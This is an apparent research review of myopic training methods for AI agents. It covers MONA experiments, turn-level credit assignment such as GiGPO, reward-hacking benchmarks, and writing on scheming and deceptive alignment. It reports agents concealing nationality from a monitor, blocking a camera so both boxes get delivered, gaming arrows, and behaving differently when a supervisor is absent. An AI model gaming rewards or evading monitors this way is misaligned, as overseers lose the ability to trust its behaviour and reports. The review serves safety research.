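Ordinary training produced agents that scored well above 0.4, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002. The agents were getting nationality past the monitor. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed this by changing the nationality in each application while keeping everything else the same, including the correct answer. The ordinary agents then did much worse, which shows that nationality was causing their decisions. The MONA agents scored about as well as an agent can without nationality, and changing it barely affected them. These results held over five random seeds.

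The monitor contributed very little. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the training rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agents still used nationality without mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. So the loan result is mostly evidence about the horizon and provides little evidence about how good an overseer's forecast has to be.

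In both language-model experiments, the designers made the hack profitable and easy to measure. A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' post asked for tests on tasks not chosen for being hackable. A team member replied that they wanted this too, but at the start of the project they had struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models in more realistic settings. The core team has since moved on to other work.

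### Blocking the camera

For longer episodes, Farquhar and colleagues used a gridworld, a small board on which a simple agent moves one square at a time. The board has 16 squares, two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want only one box delivered, so the episode ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then deliver both. An episode lasts at most 50 moves.

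Here a step is a single move. The team calculated the best policy for each horizon directly, from one move to the whole episode. They worked out the policy that delivers one box as intended and used its value function as the approval, so the overseer's forecast was perfect. With a horizon of one move, the agent delivered one box. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often.

They then added random noise to the approval. When the noise made the approval a poor forecast, an agent with a one-move horizon often failed at the task and needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without the hack. With no approval at all, the agent also needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. These results fit the method's design, which uses a short horizon to keep the agent safe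 and approval to make it competent.

MONA could work by keeping the agent from ever discovering the hack, or by not reinforcing the hack once the agent discovers it. To find out which, the team applied MONA training to a neural network that already blocked the camera every time. The training removed the behaviour in about as many updates as it takes to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. This supports the second explanation, though the test used only a 16-square board.

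How far the agent could safely look ahead also depended on the hack. In a version with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A designer who doesn't know what the hack is therefore can't know how long a horizon is safe.

### When approval depends on what happens

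The ban on outcomes is inconvenient for developers because forecasting a result takes more work than checking it. Farquhar and colleagues tested a compromise related to decoupled approval, an earlier method from *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). After the agent wrote a loan summary, a frozen model made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. Since the frozen model never learns, the agent can't coordinate with its future self.

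The hack still returned, as the agent learned to write summaries that made the frozen model's decisions depend on nationality. In the diagram, the approval now had an arrow from a later state, and the effect was the same even though another model had produced that state.

Another measurement with a frozen decision-maker shows how the hack developed under ordinary training. The team compared the agent's reward when it made its own decision with its reward when the frozen model decided from the same summaries. About half of the MONA agent's reward depended on making its own decision. For the ordinary agent, that share was very small at first and then rose to about the MONA level. The ordinary agent's early summaries therefore worked about as well on the frozen model as on the agent itself. Later the agent found a better hack, in which its summaries and decisions had adapted to each other.

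Farquhar and colleagues describe the early version as close to a single-step hack because it needs little coordination. This fits their definition of multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two jointly necessary steps. But the reward for the early hack still arrived one response after the summary that earned it. MONA blocks both versions because it gives a step no credit for later rewards, whether or not the steps are coordinated. Frozen roll-outs make the early version possible again.

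Farquhar and colleagues rank methods of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest overseer works out how it would finish the task itself and approves actions that help with that plan. This is restrictive because the overseer must be able to complete the plan. A looser overseer judges whether an action looks useful, given that the agent will carry on. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to often be the right choice, and used it in their experiments on tests and loans. An overseer can also delegate the forecast, for example to a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, leading the overseer to approve the hack. Simulating the rest of the episode is riskier still.

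In the discussion under the post, one author suggested a small exception for agents that operate a computer. The overseer could see the state immediately after each action, which would help it catch simple errors such as a click on the wrong link. The theorem allows this, since the agent already has a control incentive over that state. However, what the overseer sees depends on the size of the step. If the step is a click, it sees the next web page, but if the step is an entire booking, it sees the finished booking and is judging the outcome of the task.

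### One paper, four sizes of step

| Experiment | One step | Full episode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and code | A response of up to 4,096 tokens | Two responses |
| Loan applications | A response | Two responses |
| Camera gridworld | One move on the board | Up to 50 moves |
| Auctions | One auction, with any number of turns | A series of auctions |

The auction study is in an appendix because its results were inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a price limit for every auction, and its reward for winning was its limit minus the price it paid. The team set the limits so that each agent had the higher one in exactly half the auctions of an episode. In some versions, the agents could send each other messages.

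In this study, myopic training meant that the agents learned from one auction at a time, however many turns it took. The team expected myopic agents to start with low bids and raise them to their limits, which is the competitive outcome. They expected ordinary training, with credit across the whole series of auctions, to teach the agents to collude. The agent with the higher limit would win each auction for almost nothing, and both would profit over the series.

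The myopic agents competed, as expected, but ordinary training also produced competition. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, and their rewards rose when they did, but none of these strategies became stable. Farquhar and colleagues blame the training setup, which involved updates from several agents and much longer episodes. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether MONA prevents collusion, because no lasting collusion emerged.

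Training described as "myopic" can still reward planning across turns. When a bidder opens low to lure its opponent and exploits this five turns later, the myopic arm gives it full credit. In the loan task, however, the myopic arm gives a response no credit for what happens one response later. Both uses of the word follow the definition.

The training code implements MONA for a neural network by cutting each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adding the approval to the reward if it isn't already included, and running the usual algorithm on the pieces. Each piece of a two-response task then gets one score for a whole response, like a problem in the single-response training of DeepSeek's models. So ordinary training of a single-response model has the same horizon as MONA training of a two-response agent.

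### Looking M steps ahead

Between one step and the whole episode there are intermediate horizons. Farquhar and colleagues call the general version M-step myopia and print its objective, in slightly different notation, as

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{j=t}^{t+M} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r^I(s_j, \pi(s_j)) \Big] + r^A(s_{t+M+1}, \pi(s_{t+M+1}))$$

Rewards inside the horizon count fully or almost fully, depending on $\gamma$, and rewards beyond it don't count at all. A discount factor alone can't create this cutoff because it shrinks rewards gradually.

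The indices don't agree with the rest of the paper. A sum from $t$ to $t+M$ has $M+1$ terms, so with $M=1$ the agent would get credit for two rewards, and its approval would come from a later step still. But the paper says in several places that $M=1$ is MONA, which has one reward and one approval, both for the current step. The version that fits is

$$\sum_{j=t}^{t+M-1} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r^I(s_j, a_j) + r^A(s_{t+M-1}, a_{t+M-1})$$

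which becomes the MONA objective at $M=1$. The gridworld method, as the paper describes it, uses $M$ rounds of calculation and therefore has $M$ rewards, although it adds approval to the reward of every step instead of only the last.

One extra term can matter a great deal, as a small decision problem in the paper's appendix shows. The agent makes one choice, up or down, and then collects three rewards. An agent that looks one step ahead goes up and gets a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead goes down and gets −91. Rewards that produce these results are 1, −10 and 100 for going up and −1, 10 and −100 for going down:

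| Horizon | Up | Down | Choice | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | 1 | −1 | Up | 91 |
| Two rewards | −9 | 9 | Down | −91 |
| Three rewards | 91 | −91 | Up | 91 |

With the printed sum, an agent at $M=1$ would count two rewards and go down. The full horizon is always best for the written reward, but a longer partial horizon isn't always better than a shorter one.

Similarly, an agent with a horizon of $M$ can find a hack longer than $M$ steps if the preparatory steps happen to score well for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a search for the hack, but it prevents them from proving that a given horizon rules out hacks of a given length.

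When $M$ is greater than 1, rewards beyond the horizon can also affect an action indirectly. With a horizon of two, the action at step 5 gets credit for the reward at step 6, and the action at step 6 gets credit for the reward at step 7. Training therefore shapes the behaviour at step 6 to suit step 7, and the action at step 5 gets credit for working well with that behaviour. The reward at step 7 thus affects the action at step 5, even though it isn't in the sum of rewards for that action. The paper describes the result as hard to predict, though probably milder than full-horizon training. This indirect effect doesn't occur with a horizon of one.

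### Hacks inside one response

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits in a single step. In the coding task, a program can include a branch for each test that returns the expected answer, which gets full marks from any set of tests, however thorough. This sometimes happened, and Lindner told Filan that it happened more often under ordinary training, though he didn't know why. The designers had noticed the hack, so they could fix it separately with a penalty for long code, which removed the incentive for it.

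Flattery is another example. A chat assistant that agrees with a user's mistaken belief can earn a high score within one response, with no preparation.

Farquhar and colleagues accept single-step hacks in exchange for avoiding multi-step ones, because they assume that a single step is easier to evaluate and affects the world less. In the coding experiment, though, one step was long enough to contain the entire program, and judging the program properly would have required the good tests that the designers pretended not to have.

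MONA doesn't maximise the total reward, so it will usually score lower on it than ordinary training. This is a disadvantage when the reward is trustworthy. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and advised better monitoring instead. They expected this advice to become outdated, because an agent that trains against an imperfect monitor may learn to evade it. They compared a weak monitor to a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

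### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, a co-author of the decoupled-approval paper, had questioned the whole approach in 2020 in an essay called *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. One of his arguments is that approval and reward are interchangeable. Take any approval function $A(s,a)$ and define a reward

$$R(s,a) = A(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} A(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. An agent with ordinary, far-sighted training on $R$ values an action at $R(s,a)$ plus the discounted value of the best action that follows. If the values in the next state are given by $A$, the subtracted term cancels and the action is worth exactly $A(s,a)$. Far-sighted training on $R$ and myopic training on $A$ therefore have the same best policy.

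The conversion also works in reverse. If the designers knew the ideal reward, the ideal approval would be its $Q$ function, as in the capability result above. To choose well, the agent would have to estimate that function, which probably requires reasoning about the distant future. So Ngo saw little reason to expect that myopic training would produce a model that doesn't think ahead.

He also thought it would be expensive. Suppose an agent sends an email. Under ordinary training, the supervisor can give the email a reward of zero, wait for the reply, and then reward or penalise the result. The training algorithm traces that reward or penalty back to the email. Under myopic training, the supervisor has to judge the email before anyone has replied.

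A supervisor could avoid this by watching the full episode before approving each action, but that removes the protection, as the frozen roll-outs later showed. If a series of actions manipulates the supervisor into admiring the result, the supervisor will approve every action in the series.

A ban on outcomes doesn't entirely remove the problem either, because a supervisor's forecasts can be wrong. Filan gave Lindner an example, which he attributed to Ngo, of an AI system writing a book that is going to be propaganda for AI. A reader judges the first paragraph by imagining the rest, and approves it because they either don't realise the book will be propaganda or expect it to sell well. The agent then gets credit, within one step, for starting a long plan.

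Rohin Shah, later the senior author of MONA, had replied to Ngo in 2020. He agreed that myopic training probably doesn't produce myopic thinking, and that perfect approval and perfect reward can be converted into each other. But he argued that the two differ when feedback is imperfect. A small mistake in a reward can make a catastrophic policy the best one, because nearly any simple goal gives a capable agent reasons to seek power or resources. A small mistake in approval rarely does this, because somebody would have to approve of the steps that lead to the catastrophe. His example was a boat-racing game in which the agent learned to go round in circles collecting points, which a person judging each action would not have approved.

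Ngo responded by asking how the supervisor decides what to approve. If the supervisor approves whatever seems likely to produce more berries, the agent learns to do whatever produces more berries, with the same subgoals as before. Shah thought a supervisor would disapprove if it saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries. They traced their disagreement to whether people can judge actions without estimating their results. Shah thought that people often rely on habits and rules of thumb, and that the supervisor could be more capable than the agent if it had help from AI systems.

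The MONA experiments settle some of this. The test-writing result supports Shah on one point, since a rater with vague preferences stopped a hack it hadn't been told about. But that hack looked odd at the first step. None of the experiments includes a first response that, like the opening of Ngo's book, looks *better* to the overseer because of the harm it leads to. Lindner argues that hacks a system stumbles on will by default look worse to people than a plan they understand. That may well be true of early attempts, but the theorem leaves the agent an incentive to look good, and optimisation selects for that.

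Farquhar and colleagues accept part of the objection. They say the steps leading to a disastrous hack could each happen to be the one that looks best to people. An agent could also think about its own situation during a response and choose an action that commits its later selves to its goals. MONA training gives it no incentive to do this, but an agent selected for other qualities might do it anyway. They call this a reasonable concern, credit it largely to discussions such as Ngo's, and don't think it is inevitable.

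### Replacing the perfect overseer

The camera experiment relied on an overseer that already knew the intended policy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this overseer with one that had to learn from data. Heath first checked the original results using files that the MONA team had released. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. This check confirms the published claim, but it uses the original runs and does not independently replicate the training.

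In Heath's own runs, one simple classifier predicted the chance of intended behaviour, another predicted the chance of hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two. In the best run of this kind, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

Heath interprets this as under-training, and warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no chance to hack. The best run was limited to 1,536 moves, or about 31 full-length episodes, compared with roughly a million moves in the original. Most settings used a single random seed. We therefore can't tell from this run whether a learned overseer keeps MONA safe.

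The classifiers' design also matters. MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to recognise the hack, but an overseer that predicts hacking has learned from examples of it. A closer test would train the classifier only on whether moves look useful, give it the full million moves, and see which behaviour appears first.

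## Agents that take many turns

In the MONA experiments with tests and loans, an episode lasted two responses. An agent that shops online or looks things up may need dozens. Between responses it reads outside text such as search results, error messages or web pages, and it often earns a reward only at the end of the task. Developers of such agents mostly have the opposite goal to MONA's. They want an early turn to get credit for a success forty turns later, but they struggle to find out which turns contributed to it. Since 2025, researchers have published many methods that give each turn its own credit. In nearly all of them, that credit still includes the rewards of later turns, so the horizon is not short.

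### One score for the whole task

The simplest approach treats the whole task as one long response. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system for training agents on small interactive tasks, joins all the observations, reasoning and actions of an episode into one sequence, called a trajectory, and adds up its rewards. The version that uses GRPO compares this total with the totals of other attempts at the same task. As in single-response training, every token then gets the same advantage, whichever turn it belongs to.

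An episode in ALFWorld, the household simulation, can last up to 50 turns and exceed 20,000 tokens. A good final score therefore also reinforces every mistake the agent made along the way, such as opening the wrong drawer.

Wang and colleagues trained models with half a billion parameters on three small tasks. On two of them, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a choice between slot machines, performance improved and then collapsed. The models ended up repeating fixed phrases on the slot machines, and their average reasoning trace on Sokoban shrank from 307 tokens to about 90 in 200 updates. Wang and colleagues suspect that a sparse, delayed reward can't distinguish coherent reasoning from lucky trial and error, and they found incoherent reasoning that had earned high rewards. Larger models may be less prone to collapse, but a single score can't make this distinction at any model size.

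### Comparing turns that start from the same place

To credit turns separately, one needs something to compare each turn with. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, noticed that when an agent attempts the same task eight times, its attempts keep arriving at the same web page or the same room, partly because an unskilled agent goes round in circles. Their method, GiGPO, collects all the turns that began in the same state and compares what followed. For a turn $t$ in an episode of $T$ turns, the training code computes

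$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_k, \qquad A_t = A^E + \omega\,\big(R_t - \bar R\big)$$

$R_t$ is the return from that turn onwards, and $\bar R$ is the average return of all the turns that began in the same state. $A^E$ is the advantage of the whole trajectory. The code computes it from the trajectory's undiscounted total, as GRPO would. Feng and colleagues set the weight $\omega$ to 1. One variant also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.

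They illustrate the method with WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one attempt, the agent opens the second item in a list of search results, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In another, it clicks through to the next page of results and never finds the product. All three clicks began on the same page, so GiGPO can compare them. Suppose the purchase earns 1 and comes one turn after the right click and three turns after the wrong one, and $\gamma$ is 0.95 per turn:

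| Click on the results page | Return $R_t$ | Return minus the average |
|---|---|---|
| First item (right) | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Second item (wrong, then corrected) | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Next page (never succeeds) | 0 | −0.60 |

With $\gamma = 1$, the right and wrong items would score the same, because both attempts ended in a purchase. With $\gamma = 0$, all three clicks would score zero, because no click is rewarded by itself. The mild discount just penalizes the detour, and the comparison works only because each click gets credit for what happened later.

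GiGPO depends on states repeating exactly. If a state occurs only once, the turn taken from it has no other turn to be compared with and gets only the trajectory's advantage. On ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the groups contained only one turn. Software repair offers far fewer repeats, since two attempts rarely leave the code in exactly the same condition. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that noise or subtle differences can make identical states hard to detect.

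Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, loosen the match. Their method, ProxMO, compares a turn with the same-numbered turn in every other attempt and gives more weight to states whose text is more similar. It uses the same $R_t$, with $\gamma = 0.95$ per turn. Fang and colleagues ran all three methods in the same set-up, with Qwen models of two sizes and three random seeds:

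| Success rate on unseen tasks | GRPO, one score per trajectory | GiGPO | ProxMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.3% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion parameters | 79.8% | 89.5% | 94.5% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion parameters | 52.2% | 62.3% | 67.1% |
| WebShop, 7 billion parameters | 67.2% | 74.8% | 76.5% |

The gain from GRPO to GiGPO looks solid. Feng and colleagues had found about the same gain in their own runs, where the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld was 72.8% with GRPO and roughly 86% with GiGPO. ProxMO's lead over GiGPO is smaller, and its source is unclear. One of ProxMO's two components increases the credit for rare successes and reduces the penalty for failures on easy tasks, but at the published settings it changes an advantage by at most about 2.3%. Fang and colleagues report that removing this component lowers success in every category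 of task, which is surprising for such a small adjustment.

In the printed formula for the other component, a turn counts itself among its own neighbours. If the seven other states each have a similarity of 0.5, the turn's own return gets about 95% of the weight in the average, so subtracting the average from that return leaves almost nothing. ProxMO then relies on the trajectory's score, as GiGPO does when a state never repeats.

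Two turns that begin in the same visible state can also be different decisions if the agent reached that state by different routes. He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, found that this biased GiGPO's comparisons. They therefore compare each turn several times, first with all turns in the same state, then only with those that also share the previous state, and so on back through the agent's short memory. They give more weight to comparisons with more shared history, but they can't rely on perfect matches alone because these are rare, and such small groups give noisy estimates.

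*Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) describes an ALFWorld agent that visits the same countertop twice with empty hands, but has already found and moved the target object before one of the visits. A rule based only on the current observation treats the two visits as the same situation, although the remaining task is different. The main experiments in *PGPO* (2026) use such a rule, matching the text of the current observation without the recent history.

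### Sharper credit, same horizon

He et al. describe their approach as treating each step of a trajectory independently. In each training example, the network's input is limited to the current state and a few recent interactions, but the score is still $R_t$, the discounted sum of all rewards to the end of the episode. The training is therefore not myopic, though a reader could mistake it for myopic training because MONA also cuts episodes into separate pieces. In the setting He et al. study, only the last turn receives a reward, so the score for every earlier turn comes entirely from later reward.

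The same holds for GiGPO and ProxMO. Subtracting an average only reduces noise in the estimate of a turn's long-run contribution, just as subtracting the group average reduces noise in GRPO. *GAGPO* (2026) reports that, over the first 120 updates on ALFWorld, its turn-level advantages vary less than GiGPO's and have fewer extreme values.

Assigning credit to individual turns could be a disadvantage for safety. Suppose that on turn 3 an agent weakens a check, and on turn 40 the weakened check lets a bad result through. A single score for the whole trajectory reinforces turn 3 along with every harmless turn around it. GiGPO can compare turn 3 with the actions other attempts took in the same state, and give it more credit because weakening the check led to a higher reward. If the agent tries the hack often enough, it should therefore learn the hack faster with turn-level credit. This follows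 from the formulas, but none of these papers tests it.

### When credit really ends with the turn

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, come closest to training many-turn agents with a short horizon, although they did it for comparison and not for safety. Their main proposal gives every turn its own reward and keeps the long horizon. In the version based on GRPO, the credit for turn $k$ of $K$ is

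$$A_k = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \alpha^{\,l-k} A^I_l + \alpha^{K-k} A^O$$

$A^I_l$ is the advantage of turn $l$ on its own reward, $A^O$ is the advantage of the final answer, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, acts as a per-turn discount. With $\alpha = 0$, a turn before the last would get credit only for its own reward, which is myopic training with the turn as the unit. With any larger value, a search query also gets credit for the answer it made possible.

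One test of this method used an agent with 7 billion parameters that searched Wikipedia once and then answered a trivia question. The agent gave an exactly correct answer 50.1% of the time, compared with 33.5% for an agent whose training merged the same rewards into one score. But the method samples several alternatives at every turn, so the number of trajectories grows exponentially with the number of turns. With eight alternatives per turn, a two-turn task requires 8 trajectories and a ten-turn task requires about 134 million.

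For longer searches, Wei and colleagues used PPO. A second language model judged each turn, and exact matches determined the reward for the final answer. They also tried cutting each trajectory into single turns and training on every turn as a separate example with its own reward. The table shows average accuracy over seven sets of questions:

| Reward | Training on full trajectories | Training on separate turns |
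|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 43.2% | 33.5% |
| A reward for every turn | 44.7% | 29.3% |

Training on separate turns, each with its own reward, left the agent slightly worse than the same model with ordinary instruction training and no search training, which scored 32.0%. Agents trained this way often earned high turn rewards but still gave wrong answers. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model over-optimised the turn rewards.

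The MONA paper would lead us to expect this when approval doesn't forecast the future well enough. A judge can rate a query as sensible without predicting whether it will lead to the answer. But the separate-turn agent whose rewards came from the final answer also lost almost ten points, so splitting the task into separate turns probably did some of the harm. The experiment measured only accuracy, which a short horizon can reduce, and didn't test whether a short horizon can prevent reward hacking.

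### A discount factor needs a unit

Discounting per token and discounting per turn differ as much in short episodes as in the very long responses discussed in the opening section. Suppose an agent takes ten turns of 100 tokens each, with a discount factor of 0.99. A reward ten turns away keeps $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$ of its value if the factor applies per turn, and $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$ if it applies per token. At 0.99 per token, a reward loses half its value every 69 tokens.

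To convert between the two, write $L$ for the number of tokens in a turn:

$$\gamma_{\text{token}} = \gamma_{\text{turn}}^{\,1/L}$$

PGPO's set-up for ALFWorld allows 512 tokens per response. For turns of that length, ProxMO's discount factor of 0.95 per turn equals about 0.9999 per token. But counted from turn 1, a reward on turn 50 still keeps only 8% of its value. GiGPO and ProxMO reduce this effect by adding the advantage of the whole trajectory, which they don't discount.

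A per-token discount factor has no fixed per-turn equivalent if turns differ in length. With a per-token factor, the agent's horizon covers fewer turns when it reasons at greater length. A per-turn factor discounts once for each exchange with the outside world, however long the reasoning.

A single paper can discount by turn in one formula and by token in another. Wei and colleagues define their objective with $\gamma^k$, where $k$ counts turns, but in their PPO formula $\gamma$ multiplies the forecast for the next token. With $\gamma = 1$, the value RAGEN uses, the unit makes no difference because neither formula discounts anything. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the two formulas would describe very different training.

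### Where a turn ends

A turn is easy to recognise if an agent writes, stops and waits for a reply. Current agents often don't work like this.

Some agents call tools in the middle of a reasoning trace and continue the same trace when the result arrives. Suppose an agent makes twelve tool calls this way and then answers. The user sees one response, but there are thirteen if every outside input starts a new response. Suppose also that call 3 plants a file and call 9 reads it to pass a check. Training that ends credit at the response would reward this trick if the whole run counts as one response, but not if each outside input starts a new one. Developers using either definition could say that they train with response-level myopia.

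The usual mathematics also assumes that the model writes without interruption. In the standard formulation that Yang and colleagues describe, each token is an action and all the randomness comes from the model. But a search result adds hundreds of tokens that the model didn't choose. To handle this, Wei and colleagues define one action as a response together with the tool's reply, and leave the retrieved tokens out of the update. Their judge can then use a query's results when scoring it.

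If a tool call goes to a search engine, a judge who reads the reply before scoring the call looks only a little way ahead. But a tool call can also hand a task to another agent that works on it for an hour. The reply then contains the outcome of the whole task, and MONA forbids the judge from reading it before scoring the call.

Agents can also send several calls at once, before getting any replies. Training code usually treats these calls as one action because they are in the same response, though it doesn't have to. A per-turn discount then encourages agents to bundle calls. If an agent makes six calls over six turns and the last one earns a reward of 1, the first turn's return is 0.77 at a discount of 0.95 per turn. If it makes all six in one turn, the return is 1. Bundling also hides the intermediate states from the agent and from an overseer who scores it turn by turn.

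RAGEN's experiments with turn size come closest to testing this. Wang and colleagues let an agent make between one and seven moves per turn in Sokoban. It solved 12.1% of the puzzles with one move per turn, 33.6% with six, and 22.3% with seven. They attribute the rise to more room for planning and the drop to noise and diluted feedback. However, the limit on turns stayed the same, so an agent with more moves per turn could also make more moves in total. The experiments measured puzzle-solving, and their Sokoban setup had no hack for the agent to find.

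Most voice assistants wait for the user to finish speaking before they start thinking, which produces an awkward silence before every reply. Li and Shi (2026), in *Never Stop Thinking*, made an ordinary text model think while the user is still talking, using about 200 lines of control code and no change to the model. Speech recognition delivers the user's sentence in fragments. When a fragment arrives, the control code closes the model's current block of reasoning, inserts the fragment as a new message and lets the model continue with its earlier reasoning still in its context. It handles tool results and interruptions from the user the same way.

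In one recorded example, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Denver in a rambling sentence. The agent calls a weather service as soon as it detects the word "Denver", and speaks the forecast three seconds before the user finishes. In 20 test episodes on a live voice system, the method cut the average delay before the reply by 19%, and by 49% for requests in which the key word came early.

The number of responses in this conversation depends on how quickly the user talks and where the speech recogniser splits the audio. If each fragment starts a new response and credit does not carry over between responses, the call to the weather service gets no credit for the forecast, because the agent speaks the forecast only after more input has arrived. This rule lets a chat assistant plan a 20,000-token essay, but it would give this agent no reason to call a tool early unless an overseer rewarded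 the call itself. Seconds might be a more stable unit here, and Li and Shi already use them to measure how early an agent calls a tool.

Their results also show how an overseer's scores can mislead. Seven models got higher marks from a language-model judge when they thought during the conversation. The result reversed for all seven with a judge from a different model family, and most of the advantage disappeared for six when the first judge could no longer see the reasoning. Models that Li and Shi had trained on a judge's scores scored higher with that judge but completed fewer of the listed requirements when they thought than when they didn't. Training on checkable results instead, in the last of five stages, raised the completion rate on tasks with streaming input from 48% to 73%. Shortening the credit horizon and replacing later rewards with an overseer's approval means relying on a judge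 of this kind.

### Reward hacking under finer credit

Developers of turn-level methods have mostly measured success rates. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) measures reward hacking in text versions of a well-known set of small board games. In some of these games, the reward the agent sees differs from a hidden score for what the designers want. In Absent Supervisor, the shortest path to the goal crosses a forbidden square, and crossing it lowers the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track but is rewarded for driving over arrows.

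The experiments trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, the models scored near the floor on both the visible reward and the hidden score. After training, the visible reward was well above the hidden score. In Boat Race, the models learned to move back and forth over a single arrow. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters collected a visible reward of about 22 this way, with a hidden score near zero.

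Çağatan and Zhao then tested whether coarse credit was the cause by replacing GRPO with GiGPO, which assigns credit more finely. On Absent Supervisor, the agents converged on the same shortcut. GiGPO also made no difference on Island Navigation, where the smaller models had learned to walk into the water because it ended the episode quickly. They attribute this to a failure to explore. The models settle on the first strategy that earns reward and never try the safe one, so GiGPO has no better turns to compare with.

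That explanation fits Boat Race, where completing laps would have earned about 50. It fits Absent Supervisor less well, because the largest model there reached a visible reward of about 40, close to the estimated maximum, while its hidden score stayed around 25. The run stopped before it had fully converged, but an agent near the maximum has little left to discover. The shortcut earns more visible reward when the supervisor is away, so an agent with a more accurate estimate of long-run reward would favour it just as strongly.

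Both arms of this comparison credit each move with rewards through the end of the episode, so the comparison varies how finely credit is divided but keeps the horizon fixed. A test of myopia would train the same agents with credit that ends after one move, after a few moves and at the end of the game, then compare their hidden scores. The camera experiment in the MONA paper did this with a simple agent that chose one square at a time. None of the turn-level methods above has been tested this way with a language model.

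In Boat Race, a one-move horizon would remove part of the incentive to move back and forth over the same arrow. Stepping back off the arrow earns nothing by itself, so the agent would get no credit for setting up the next visit. But the moves between one arrow and the next also earn nothing, so the agent would have no reason to complete a lap unless an overseer approved of those moves.

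## What carries over from one episode to the next

Turn-level methods stop assigning credit at the end of the episode, so they are myopic at the level of the episode, provided that training rewards nothing after it. Setting this boundary in the training code doesn't always keep later results from shaping the model, though designers tend to assume it does because they chose the boundary.

### The episode designers name and the one training creates

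Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming stretch of activity that ends with a reward and that designers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with one user. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time after an action over which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences. It extends to the last consequences of the action that causally affect the updates to the model's weights.

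If training runs from 1 January to 1 July 2023, no update can depend on anything that happens after the run, so the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, though it may be far shorter.

The definition covers the pressure that training applies, and the model's own goals may extend beyond the episode. In one of Carlsmith's examples, training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The model could learn to want as many coins as possible forever, and this goal might earn just as much reward. The incentivized episode would still last ten minutes, because training never punishes the model for ignoring what happens after that. Similarly, evolution has never selected people for their effects a trillion years ahead, yet some people care about those effects.

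Reward within the episode might even favour goals that extend beyond it. This could happen through *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves as its designers want during training so that it can pursue other goals later. *Non-myopia stories*, a collection of arguments about how models might come to care about later episodes, gives the example of an AI system that earns reward for each day's stamps but wants only blue ones. It passes up other stamps and loses reward. If an update made it care about blue stamps indefinitely, it might start collecting every colour to avoid further changes to its goals, and its daily reward would rise. An update could just as well make it want all stamps, but lengthening a goal may take a smaller change to the network than replacing it. Nobody has shown which change is smaller, so this route remains a conjecture.

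The intuitive and incentivized episodes usually coincide if the environment resets after each reward and the model can't affect later episodes. They differ if someone treats the prediction of one token as an episode. The experiments on pre-caching showed that losses on later tokens also shape the computation at earlier ones, so pre-training can reward looking ahead.

Forecasts are harder to classify. Suppose a model acts at time 1 and its coins arrive at time 5, but at time 2 a supervisor predicts how many will arrive, and at time 3 the training code updates the model using that prediction. If the prediction is perfect, the update is identical to one made after counting the coins. Carlsmith chooses not to count this indirect sensitivity to later outcomes, so the incentivized episode does not extend to time 5. By this rule, MONA's incentivized episode is a single step, however far ahead its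 overseer looks.

### Per-step and per-episode myopia

Evan Hubinger had used the episode boundary in safety proposals three years earlier. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) compares schemes such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Hubinger then proposed a variant in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One model, the predictor, estimates what a person will think about a question after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model, the adversary, writes an argument meant to move that estimate as far as possible. They take turns until the estimate settles, and the developers then keep the predictor and discard the adversary. A step is one argument, and an episode is the whole exchange about one question.

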